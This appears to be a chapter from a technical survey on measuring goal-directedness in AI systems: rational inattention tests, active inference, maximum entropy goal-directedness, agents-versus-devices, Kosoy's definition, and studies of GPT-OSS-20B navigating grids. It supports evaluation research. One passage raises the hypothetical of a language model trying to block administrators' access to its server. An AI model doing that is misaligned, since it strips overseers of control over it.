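The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean asked what an observer can test without knowing the penalty for attention, or even assuming that it depends on mutual information. Caplin points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (2016) that ordinary records of choices are not enough, because they don't separate what people want from what they perceive. The test in Caplin and Dean's *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2014) therefore uses tables like the one above, which give the frequency of each action in each state. The test has two conditions.

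**No improving action switches.** An agent should make the best use of whatever it has learned. For every action a that it takes and every alternative b,

Σ P(a, s) U(a, s) ≥ Σ P(a, s) U(b, s)

where P(a, s) is the share of rounds in which the state is s and the agent chooses a, and the sums run over states. People who answered "49 red" for 5 points were right 65% of the time (0.37 out of 0.57), so they had no reason to switch, and the same goes for "51 red". But suppose a correct "51 red" had earned 20 points instead of 5, and people had answered in the same way. Each "49 red" would have earned 3.2 points on average, when "51 red" on those same occasions would have earned 7.0. The same frequencies would then fail, because the agent could have done better without learning anything more.

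**No improving attention cycles.** An agent should also direct its attention to where it is worth most. Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states, in which an agent has to name the state in two different problems:

| Problem | Reward for naming state 1 | Reward for naming state 2 | Frequency of correct choice in each state | Expected reward | Expected reward with the other problem's attention |
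|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 2/3 | 10 | 11.25 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 3/4 | 7.5 | 6.67 |

The agent pays closer attention in problem B, where less is at stake. Its total reward is 17.5, but swapping its ways of paying attention between the two problems would have raised it to about 17.92. No cost of attention can explain this, because the agent's choice in A makes sense only if closer attention costs at least 1.25 more than looser attention, and its choice in B makes sense only if it costs at most 0.83 more. With more than two problems, the condition requires that the agent couldn't increase its total reward by moving its ways of paying attention around any cycle of problems.

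Caplin and Dean prove that an agent's choices fit some cost of attention exactly when they satisfy both conditions. According to *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021), the second condition is a special case of an older axiom that economists use to check whether purchases at different prices fit a single utility function.

When choices do pass, the same inequalities limit what the cost can be. In the experiment with the balls, the extra attention people gave for a 95-point reward cost them the equivalent of between 0.4 and 7.6 points. That is a wide range, and passing reveals even less about how the agent decides, which is what Simon wanted to know. Caplin and Dean show that the conditions stay the same even if we also assume that the agent learns in stages, or that more informative ways of paying attention always cost at least as much as less informative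 ones.

To apply the test, we must already know the possible states, how likely each one is, which actions are available and, above all, the utility of each action in each state. It tests whether an agent pursues a given goal sensibly, and the agent's behaviour can show that it does not.

### Who passes

The people who judged the balls satisfied both conditions. Caplin, Martin and colleagues also tested and rejected Sims's assumption of a fixed capacity, which implies that accuracy is the same at every reward. In another experiment, people judged whether a display had more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. Their accuracy rose from 63% for 1 point to 69% for 16 points, then slipped to 68% for 32 points. In a task like this, the second condition requires that accuracy never fall as the reward rises, so these choices fail it, though the final drop is small enough to be due to chance.

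In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) applied the test to CheXNeXt, a neural network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. The utility is known here because researchers choose the loss function, which sets the penalty for each error in training. Only about 1.3% of the 112,120 X-rays showed pneumonia, so developers usually give errors on those cases extra weight. The researchers trained networks with weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 on the pneumonia cases. The networks' confidence scores were too high by about the amount each loss function encourages, as the first condition requires.

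The results did not fit a fixed capacity. After the researchers corrected the scores for the change of weight, the networks trained with a weight of 0.7 did best on all three loss functions, including the two used to train other networks. This could still be consistent with a cost of learning if what those networks learned had a higher cost. The researchers call such costs "pseudo-costs" because they may have nothing to do with time or electricity. The networks satisfied the second condition only narrowly, with 53% of resampled data sets satisfying it. The test still had some power, because any other matching of networks to loss functions would have failed it.

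The training process is the optimiser in this experiment. The finished network computes no loss when it scores a new X-ray, so the result is evidence about how training responds to a loss function, and much weaker evidence that the network itself has a goal.

### When nobody knows the utility

For most AI systems, an observer wants to find out the utility function. Caplin and Dean extend their test to unknown utility functions, excluding only those that make the agent always indifferent. Suppose option a gives prize x in state 1 and prize y in state 2, option b gives the reverse, and option c always gives x. When offered all three, an agent picks a in state 1 and b in state 2, so it always gets x. When offered only a and b, it always picks a.

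The first set of choices implies that the agent prefers x. Since it could have had x by picking c without any attention, it must lose no utility by telling the states apart. It should then have told them apart when c was missing. No preference between x and y can explain both sets of choices, however much utility the agent loses through attention.

This argument works because x and y keep their value from one problem to the next. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) drop that restriction by letting the utility function differ between environments, and they apply the two conditions to language models. In one example, a model based on Llama sorted posts into six levels of hate speech. From 200 of its answers, they reconstructed a utility function that was highest for correct labels, especially for the most toxic posts. They conclude that such models behave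 as rationally inattentive agents.

With that much freedom, however, almost any system passes. For each environment, let the utility of an action in a given state be the logarithm of that state's probability given that action, and let the cost be the mutual information. Every table of frequencies then satisfies both conditions, provided that none of these probabilities is zero. This utility function is just copied from the behaviour, like the function U that rewards the twitching robot for twitching.

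*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) acknowledges that the test "loses specificity" when utility and cost are both unknown, since a constant utility with no cost always passes. It therefore requires the choices to satisfy each condition by some margin, as Jain and Krishnamurthy also do. This excludes constant utilities but generally not the logarithmic ones, because multiplying every utility and cost by a large enough number produces any margin required. Keeping the same utility function across situations, as Caplin and Dean do, is a better safeguard.

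### Goals as preferred observations

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience developed by Karl Friston and others, also describes agents as minimising a free energy, but a different one. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish the trade-off between utility and information cost from *variational free energy*, which measures error. Suppose an agent has a model p of how hidden states s produce observations o. Working out exactly what to believe after an observation is often too hard, so the agent uses a simpler distribution q and minimises

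F(q) = Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(s, o)] = KL(q‖p(s|o)) − log p(o)

The last term does not depend on q, so minimising F brings q as close as possible to the exact answer. The formula contains no utility function and no parameter for how heavily to penalise information use. The agent saves effort by considering only simple distributions.

Goals take the form of preferred observations. An agent that wants cheese has a further distribution, C, which gives a high probability to observing cheese, and it favours plans that it expects to lead to such observations. This amounts to giving each observation o a utility of log C(o). If C gives cheese a probability of 0.9 and an electric shock 0.1, the difference in utility is log 9, or about 2.2. A strong preference and a high β can't be distinguished from C alone, because C reflects only their product. The agent also favours plans that it expects to reduce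 its uncertainty, so information has a value of its own, whereas the free energy functional only penalises it.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose to define AI agency by three requirements. An agent's actions must come from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from its model of the world, and be traceable to the internal states that caused them. The last requirement goes beyond Dennett's test and Caplin and Dean's, neither of which involves examining the system's internal states.

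Behaviour alone cannot refute the proposal. Wilson and colleagues write that rationality "is guaranteed given the agent's generative model", and they attribute any unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or a faulty model. An observer could still refute a claim of agency by looking inside the system and finding nothing that works as a belief or a preference. This check is easy for the simulated maze-runner in their example, because its preferences are written into its program. GPT-OSS-20B has no component labelled as a belief or a preference, so researchers would first have to find one that works as either.

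Their measure of agency is *empowerment*, the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions could carry about what it expects to observe next. For a single choice among three actions, this is about 1.58 bits if each action leads to a different observation, and zero if the actions make no difference. The calculation does not include preferences, so an agent that is indifferent between cheese and a shock can score as highly as a hungry one. Empowerment therefore measures how much influence a system expects to have. A system would need this influence to pursue a goal, but could also have it without a goal.

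## How can goal-directedness be measured against a bounded agent?

Empowerment leaves out preferences, so it cannot measure how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues based on Dennett's intentional stance, starts from a candidate goal and compares two predictions of what the system will do. One assumes that the system pursues the goal with some level of ability, and the other is a uniformly random guess. The more accurate the first prediction is compared with the second, the higher the system's MEG.

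### The calculation

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. There is cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which before it moves. An observer calculates its MEG in four steps:

1. **Choose the variables.** Decision variables record what the system does, and target variables record what it might care about. Here the decision is whether the mouse goes left or right, and the target is whether it gets the cheese.
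2. **Model every level of ability.** Given a utility function over the target, the observer works out the bounded-rational policy for every β, with a uniform default.
3. **Find the best predictor.** Each of these policies gives some probability to whatever the mouse does. The observer averages the logarithm of that probability over the mouse's behaviour and picks the β with the highest average.
4. **Subtract the score of guessing.** A uniform guess among n actions always scores log(1/n).

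If P_β is the bounded-rational policy, then

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a|s) − log(1/n)]

where E averages over the situations s that arise and the actions a that the system takes in them. If there are several decisions, the observer adds up their terms.

Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, and its utility is 1 with the cheese and −1 without it. The bounded-rational policy heads for the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). The best-fitting β is log 2, which makes this probability 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing at random, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always heads for the cheese, the best-fitting β is infinite and the average log probability is 0, so its MEG is 0.69 nats.

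MEG can be read as an amount of evidence. Over ten trials, the 80% mouse provides about 1.9 nats, so the best goal-based prediction typically assigns the mouse's behaviour about seven times the probability that guessing does.

Ortega and Braun derived the formula for P_β from the resources an agent uses to make a decision. MacDermott and colleagues derive the same formula by looking for the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so that an observer predicting the mouse's behavior assumes nothing about it beyond its goal and its level of success.

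An observer who has only a record of the mouse's behaviour can average over that record instead. This overestimates MEG slightly, because the observer chooses β to fit the same record. A mouse that moves at random has a MEG of zero, but estimates based on ten trials would average about 0.05 nats. The error can be much larger if the observer also searches through many utility functions.

### Three properties

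MEG does not depend on the utility function's zero point or unit, both of which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves open. Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the prediction unchanged. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring goals from behaviour, lacks this property if an observer inserts a known utility function directly into its formula. For the perfect mouse, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed.

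MEG is also bounded between zero and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one, and scores lower if it is one of many, because its success is then more likely to be an accident. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, reaching 27.7 nats for twenty moves with four options each, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

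MEG is zero if the system's decisions have no causal effect on the target. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one.

### Means that look like ends

A system that pursues an end usually has to bring about other things first. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it sometimes has to appear at least as goal-directed towards these means as towards the end. Let D be the system's decisions, T the end and S the variables in between. If D provides no further information about T once S is known, then

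MEG towards T ≤ MEG towards S

Any utility function over T can be converted into one over S by giving each value of S the average utility of the values of T that follow from it. This average is the same under every policy, because the decisions affect T only through S. The two utility functions therefore give every policy the same expected utility, so anything an observer can predict from a goal about T can also be predicted from some goal about S.

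MacDermott and colleagues call S a *pseudo-terminal* goal. They conclude that an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's variables must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's, so an observer need not wait for its long-term plans to succeed. This holds only if the agent's decisions affect next week entirely through tomorrow's variables, so the result does not cover decisions the agent makes after tomorrow.

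Leaving out a target variable can hide the goal completely. The perfect mouse ends up on each side half the time, so its MEG with respect to its final position alone is zero. Adding the cheese's position to the target variables raises its MEG to 0.69. For the same reason, when an agent follows instructions, the target variables should include the instruction.

The theorem also means that MEG cannot always distinguish a final goal from a means to it. An experimenter can sometimes tell them apart by making the means useless. When Arghal and colleagues put a locked door between GPT-OSS-20B and the goal square, the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door, it collected the key in 17% of runs. This suggests that the model pursued the key mostly, but not entirely, as a means of reaching the goal square.

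### The least information that a score requires

When the utility function is known, the definitions imply that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) also equals the smallest KL divergence from the uniform policy among policies that achieve the same expected utility as the system. This connects MEG to the cost of information.

The derivation is short for a single decision. From the formula for the bounded-rational policy,

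log P_β(a|s) − log(1/n) = βU(s, a) − log Z(s), where Z(s) = (1/n) Σ exp(βU(s, a))

If the system's expected utility is u, averaging over its behaviour gives

βu − E[log Z(s)]

The decision does not affect which situations arise, so the last term is the same for every policy. The score of each β, and therefore MEG, depends on the system's behaviour only through u.

MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of this score, as β varies, is u minus the expected utility of P_β. At the best β the slope is zero, so P_β achieves exactly u. Now take any policy P′ that also achieves u. Its KL divergence from the uniform policy, averaged over situations, has two parts:

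KL(P′‖uniform) = KL(P′‖P_β) + MEG

MEG is the same for all such policies, and the other part is zero only when P′ is P_β, so MEG is the minimum. For a perfect system, the best β is infinite and the result holds in the limit.

In a sequence of decisions, each step also includes the value of later choices. When the observer adds up the steps, these values cancel between consecutive steps, leaving only the value of the starting state. The result then applies to the whole sequence.

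For the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, u is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and Z is (2 + ½)/2 = 1.25. The formula gives 0.69 × 0.6 − log 1.25 = 0.19, as before. The table applies it to other mice, with the cheese equally likely to be on either side:

| Mouse | Correct when cheese is left | Correct when cheese is right | KL from uniform (nats) | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
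| Always goes left | 100% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Usually finds the cheese | 80% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Better on the left | 100% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Always finds the cheese | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Usually avoids the cheese | 20% | 20% | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A mouse that always goes left is as far from random as one that always gets the cheese, but its maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero because always going left doesn't help it get the cheese. A mouse that finds the cheese more reliably on the left than on the right is 0.36 nats from random, but its MEG is only 0.19 because another mouse gets the cheese just as often while being 0.19 nats from random.

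The derivation also implies that a small increase in u raises MEG by β nats per unit of utility, which matches the role of β in Ortega and colleagues' theory. But MEG is the least information that the performance requires, and the system may have used more. MEG also does not measure computation, for the same reasons that KL divergence in general does not.

The result also shows a serious weakness in MEG. For a given goal and environment, MEG ranks all systems that do better than chance by their average score on the task. It adds a common scale, based on how precisely a system has to act to get that score. An expert who is hardly trying and a beginner who is trying hard therefore have the same MEG if they perform equally well. To tell them apart, an observer needs an independent estimate of what each can do, which a later test by Tom Everitt and colleagues provides.

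A habit can also be mistaken for a goal. Suppose the cheese is on the left in 80% of trials. A mouse that always goes left, whatever it smells, gets the cheese 80% of the time, and its MEG is 0.19. If the observer used the mouse's habit as the default instead of the uniform policy, the score would be zero, but the observer would have to know the habit beforehand.

### Computing MEG on a cliff

To compute MEG in a Markov decision process, MacDermott and colleagues start with a guess at β and work out a policy backwards from the last step, as in Ortega and colleagues' decision trees. The algorithm raises β if this policy has a lower expected utility than the system, lowers β if it has a higher one, and repeats until the two expected utilities match.

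When the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest value given by any utility function in a chosen class. A second algorithm searches for that function by adjusting β and a neural network that assigns a utility to each state. The search may miss the best network, so its result is only a lower bound on MEG. For utility functions over a target, this version of MEG depends only on how often the behaviour produces each outcome.

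MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff that runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

In the first experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy but made a random move with probability ε:

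| ε | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the best utility function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fell towards zero as the moves became more random. The slight rise at the end of the middle column may mean that the last policy did a little worse than chance, since MEG also increases as performance falls below chance.

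In the second experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the researchers made the task easier by enlarging the goal region:

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward (nats) | MEG for the best utility function found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues report that MEG for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score does fall up to three goal squares, but it rises again at four. MEG for the best utility function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behavior more precisely than the true reward does.

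With one goal square, the search found a utility function that scored 34.3, but the true reward scores 37.8. If the network could represent the true reward, the search missed a higher-scoring utility function.

The drop for imperfect policies is more worrying. An optimal policy for the single goal square has a MEG of 37.8, but with one random move in ten this falls to 2.4. This is probably because a random move near the cliff often loses 10 points, which lowers the average reward to a level that a much less precise policy could match. The best utility function found for this noisier policy scored 26.1, so an observer who used these scores to identify the agent's goal would reject the reward that its policy was designed to maximise.

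### When MEG misleads

MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the target is the system's own actions and the class of utility functions is broad enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as the twitching robot does with U. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. Another remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions, as description-length criteria do.

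MEG also depends on how finely the observer describes the agent's actions. If a mouse can move in four directions and always takes the only one that leads to cheese, its MEG is log 4, or 1.39 nats. If the observer records only whether the mouse moved towards the cheese, the same behaviour scores 0.69 nats.

MEG also measures a system's goal-directedness only in the situations it actually meets. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how behaviour changes under intervention. This builds on earlier work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that adapts when the effects of its actions change. For example, moving the cheese to the right would distinguish the mouse that always goes left from one that seeks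 the cheese. However, Kenton and colleagues' method gives only a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on how the observer labels the variables in the causal model.

Computing MEG may also be impractical for complex systems. The observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of behaviour is not enough. Searching for the best policy and utility function may take too much computation when there are many possible states.

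A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time has the same MEG as one that finds it 80% of the time. This makes some sense, because consistently avoiding something is no more accidental than consistently getting it. But an evaluator needs to distinguish the two to know whether a system is protecting people or harming them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance.

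### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard criticise MEG, among other measures, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. In their first example, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. They raise the same problem with a stone that cannot move. They acknowledge that MEG is zero in both cases, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

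MEG is better understood as an amount of evidence than as a share of the maximum, which is how this reply treats it. A grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, so the observer has to add some to find out.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in no matter which way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer formalises the situation. If the target is only whether the mouse falls in, every policy does equally well and MEG is zero. If the target includes how soon it falls in, a mouse that takes the shortest route can score above zero. The two targets are different hypotheses about what the mouse is pursuing, so their scores can differ without contradiction.

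Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. An observer can test the mouse in situations where these goals would lead to different behavior, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, and compare the MEG of each candidate goal. This rules out some goals but never leaves exactly one, because goals that assign the same utilities in every test have the same score. The theorem about pseudo-terminal goals shows that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable.

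A rough answer may still be useful. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that might try to block administrators' access to its server. An evaluator would want to know about this even without knowing whether the model valued blocking access for its own sake.

In a final example, two mice each respond to the other's choice. The causal graph then contains a loop, which the models behind MEG don't allow. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The observer can remove part of the problem by giving each move a time, since a mouse can respond only to moves that have already happened. The observer can also treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the first mouse's environment. A trick that misleads the second mouse is then a plan that works in that environment. But if the second mouse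 would change its policy in response to the first mouse's policy, holding that policy fixed gives the wrong prediction of what a better or worse first mouse would achieve.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases, and from similar problems with looking for goals inside a system, that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system and does not reveal a property of the system itself. Biologists have a similar dispute about organisms. *Goal attributions in biology* considers whether statements that organisms have goals are literally true, an anthropomorphic bias or a valuable heuristic.

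MEG does describe a relation between a system and a model. As with Dennett's test, though, the result is a matter of fact once observers agree on the variables, the utility function, the default and the environment. Speed is similarly relative to a frame of reference but still objective. However, nobody has a rule for converting MEG between sets of variables the way physicists convert speeds between frames. A report of a MEG score should therefore always state all four choices.

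Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can have practical value in suitable settings. They would prefer to observe AI systems in realistic simulations with many agents, and to study features such as persistence without assuming that the systems have goals. Simulations would provide better data than a mouse in a grid would, but an evaluator would still have to decide which patterns of behaviour indicate a goal.

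### From mice to language models

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only on small grids, and the closest studies of language models do not compute it. Arghal and colleagues cite MEG but compare GPT-OSS-20B's moves with optimal ones. Because MEG depends only on performance, their results still allow a rough estimate. In their densest mazes, only one route connects any two squares, so exactly one of the four moves is best. If the utility function counts best moves, the model's accuracy of 66.6% gives a MEG of about 0.38 nats per move, out of a possible 1.39. On an open square with two equally good moves, perfect accuracy would give 0.69. Both scores are well above zero, so the model still counts as having the goal in the densest mazes, whereas it would not if having a goal required acting optimally.

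MacDermott and colleagues also hoped to measure goal-directedness using utility functions that take a network's internal activity as input. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be read from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But this failure may be specific to weights. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder on GPT-OSS-20B's activity, and it correctly labelled between 83% and 99% of goal squares, depending on grid size, though it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Even a perfect decoder would show only that the model represents where the goal square is, not that it is trying to get there.

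Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, came closer to the original plan. They ran GPT-OSS-20B 200 times on a 9×9 grid with a key and a locked door, and fitted a utility function to its moves, using its internal activity as input. They set β to 1, which restricts the fit little because the utilities can grow or shrink instead. In held-out states, the function correctly predicted 45.2% of the moves that the model made after reasoning. It predicted 29.2% of the moves made without reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. These accuracy rates can't be converted into MEG, which is calculated from log probabilities.

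The researchers also used the fitted utilities to estimate how much utility each move lost compared with the best move given the model's decoded beliefs. The average loss fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the decoder located the model less accurately after reasoning. But they fitted a separate utility function for each condition, and the two functions may not share a unit. MEG avoids this problem because it does not depend on the utility function's scale.

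A uniform default also fits this model poorly. Before reasoning, the model gave the move it eventually made an average probability of 0.66 when that move was to the right, but only 0.14 when it was up or down. On a route that runs mostly to the right, this bias toward moving right would raise MEG even without a goal.

The low prediction rates do not show that the model has no goal. In a separate test on a four-room grid, Okcu and colleagues fitted utilities to the best moves instead of the model's own, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The model's internal activity therefore contains enough information to identify good moves. At points sampled throughout its reasoning on the key-and-door task, the move it favoured was among the best available 76.7% of the time. The simple hypothesis that it takes the shortest route to the goal may therefore predict its moves better than the fitted utility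 function does.

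## Can the length or cost of a policy show that it pursues a goal?

One way to stop MEG from giving the twitching robot a perfect score is to penalise complexity. A system then pursues a goal if "it optimises U" describes its behaviour more briefly than a direct list of its responses. The function that rewards the robot for each of its twitches fails this test, because describing the function means listing the twitches.

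*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates the idea with three of Dennett's examples. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor account of a falling stone because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it keeps the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. It still counts as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is a shorter description than its weights, which are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

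### Why optimality needs a price

The twitching robot's problem remains when an observer attributes beliefs as well as a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) represents a system's supposed goal and beliefs together as an imagined environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings and produces a hidden signal of success or failure at each step. An observer may attribute this environment to the system if no other policy is more likely to succeed at least once.

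Every policy is optimal for some such environment. Every deterministic policy is also the *only* optimal policy for some environment, such as one where any departure from it makes success permanently impossible.

McGregor and colleagues also prove that, in this framework, an optimal agent's later behaviour always fits beliefs updated as if it had learned that it had not yet succeeded. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and entering room X, and a 10% chance of failing and entering room Y. The rooms look the same, but action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y. The agent should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were certain to be in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

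This can fail when memory is limited. For example, a driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. His best policy is to turn off with probability one half at each exit. McGregor and colleagues show that in a problem of this kind, no beliefs attributed to the agent update in the way described.

They acknowledge having no way to rank attributions, and they present their theorem as a challenge to attempts to detect agents from behaviour, including that of Orseau and colleagues. A penalty for complexity meets the challenge, because an environment that punishes every departure from a policy takes as long to describe as the policy itself. But detection then depends entirely on the penalty, so it matters a great deal how the observer sets it.

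### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two sets of hypotheses. A *device* is a rule that gives the probability of each output from the system's past inputs and outputs. An *agent* has a utility function u and takes one of the best actions for u with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε. Given the inputs x, each set assigns a weighted average probability to the outputs y:

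M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x), summed over devices d

M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x), summed over utility functions u

The weights w in each set add up to 1, and π_u is the agent's policy averaged over all values of ε. If the observer thinks at first that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent|x, y) = M_g(y|x) / [M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x)]

Suppose a system makes twenty moves, and each is the only best move for the same goal, which is one of four equally weighted goals. Averaging over ε gives those moves a probability of 1/21 under that goal, so M_g is at least 1/84. Choosing randomly among four options at each move would give the same sequence a probability of about one in a trillion.

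The researchers tested the method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, each of which was a possible goal. Devices could respond only to the type of cell in front of them and their own last move. This makes 24 situations and more than 100 trillion deterministic rules. The table gives the negative log probability of each trajectory in nats, so the lower number marks the better explanation:

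| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then switches to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

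The system that took almost twice as long as necessary to reach the blue balloon counts as an agent, with odds of nearly 100,000 to 1. The balloon was hard to reach, so reaching it even inefficiently is strong evidence of agency. The system that switched balloons counts as an agent only because the researchers allowed for changes of goal. Without this, its agent score is 92.1 and the device explanation scores better.

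The method gives the random system a 92% probability of being a device, which is misleading because guessing uniformly at every step would score 138.6, better than either explanation. The method only compares its two sets of hypotheses, so it can favor one even when both do badly.

The result for the wall-follower also depends on which goals the observer includes. The four goals did not include avoiding walls, though Orseau and colleagues note that one might be tempted to attribute that goal to the system. Including it would probably not have changed the result, because on open ground most moves avoid walls equally well, so the goal would not predict which one the system makes.

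### When computation is free

To apply the method more widely, Orseau and colleagues suggest including every possible program as a device, with weight 2^(−ℓ) for a program of ℓ bits. But they point out that one of these programs is an interpreter that takes a utility function and works out the best actions. If the interpreter is c bits long, every agent with an ℓ-bit utility function is also a device of about ℓ + c bits. The odds in favour of "agent" therefore cannot exceed about 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches.

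Conversely, any deterministic device can be described as an agent whose goal is to behave like that device, and this description is only slightly longer. So if we ignore the computation required, length alone barely distinguishes describing something as an agent from describing it as a device.

Penalising running time helps, but Orseau and colleagues warn that if the penalty applies only to devices, everything may look like an agent, because agents' planning goes unpenalised. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of an agent's goal twice, with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). Suppose a device has a 1,000-bit program and its running time adds 50 bits, for a total of 1,050. The same system can be described as an agent whose goal is to behave like this device. That description totals about 1,000 bits if the goal is counted once, so the system is classed as an agent, but 2,000 if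 it is counted twice, so the system is correctly classed as a device. However, double counting also gives a real agent with a 300-bit goal a total of 600 bits, and it will be classed as a device containing the same goal and a planner unless the planner's length and running time add more than 300 bits. The observer has to choose how heavily to weight the goal's length, and nothing in the system's behaviour determines that choice.

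### Kosoy's definition

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, changes the comparison. Instead of asking how well a goal reproduces a system's behaviour, she asks how complex a policy has to be to do at least as well. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that, for every policy π′,

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

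The symbols have these meanings:

- **ζ** is the environment the agent supposedly expects. It gives the probability of each observation after any history of actions and observations.
- **U** assigns a number to each whole history, by adding up rewards that count for less the later they come.
- **E_ζπ[U]** is the expected utility of following π in ζ.
- **C** is complexity. It is a weighted sum of five quantities: the length of the program that builds an object such as a policy, the logarithm of the time the program takes, the memory it uses, and the same two costs for running the finished object.
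- **ζ₀** is a default prior, which gives each possible environment a probability proportional to 2^(−C).
- **D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ)** is the KL divergence between the default prior and ζ.
- **g** is a positive margin, in bits.

For a neural network, the resources for building the policy are those used in training, and the resources for running it are those needed to use the trained network. Time is counted by its logarithm so that searching through every string of n bits, which takes about 2^n steps, counts about as much as storing n bits.

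Kosoy intends the penalties on U and ζ to stop an observer from hiding the policy in either of them, but the penalty on ζ is too weak. Suppose ζ gives a probability of 0.001 to ζ₀ and 0.999 to a world where a green light goes out permanently if the agent departs from a particular random sequence of 1,000 left and right twitches. U is 1 if the light is on at the end and 0 otherwise. Any policy that does as well as the twitching one must contain the whole sequence, which takes about 1,000 bits. But U is short, and the KL divergence is at most 10 bits because ζ still includes ζ₀ at a thousandth of its original weight, so the meaningless twitches get a high score.

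A later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), avoids this problem by charging for the full description of the prior:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)]

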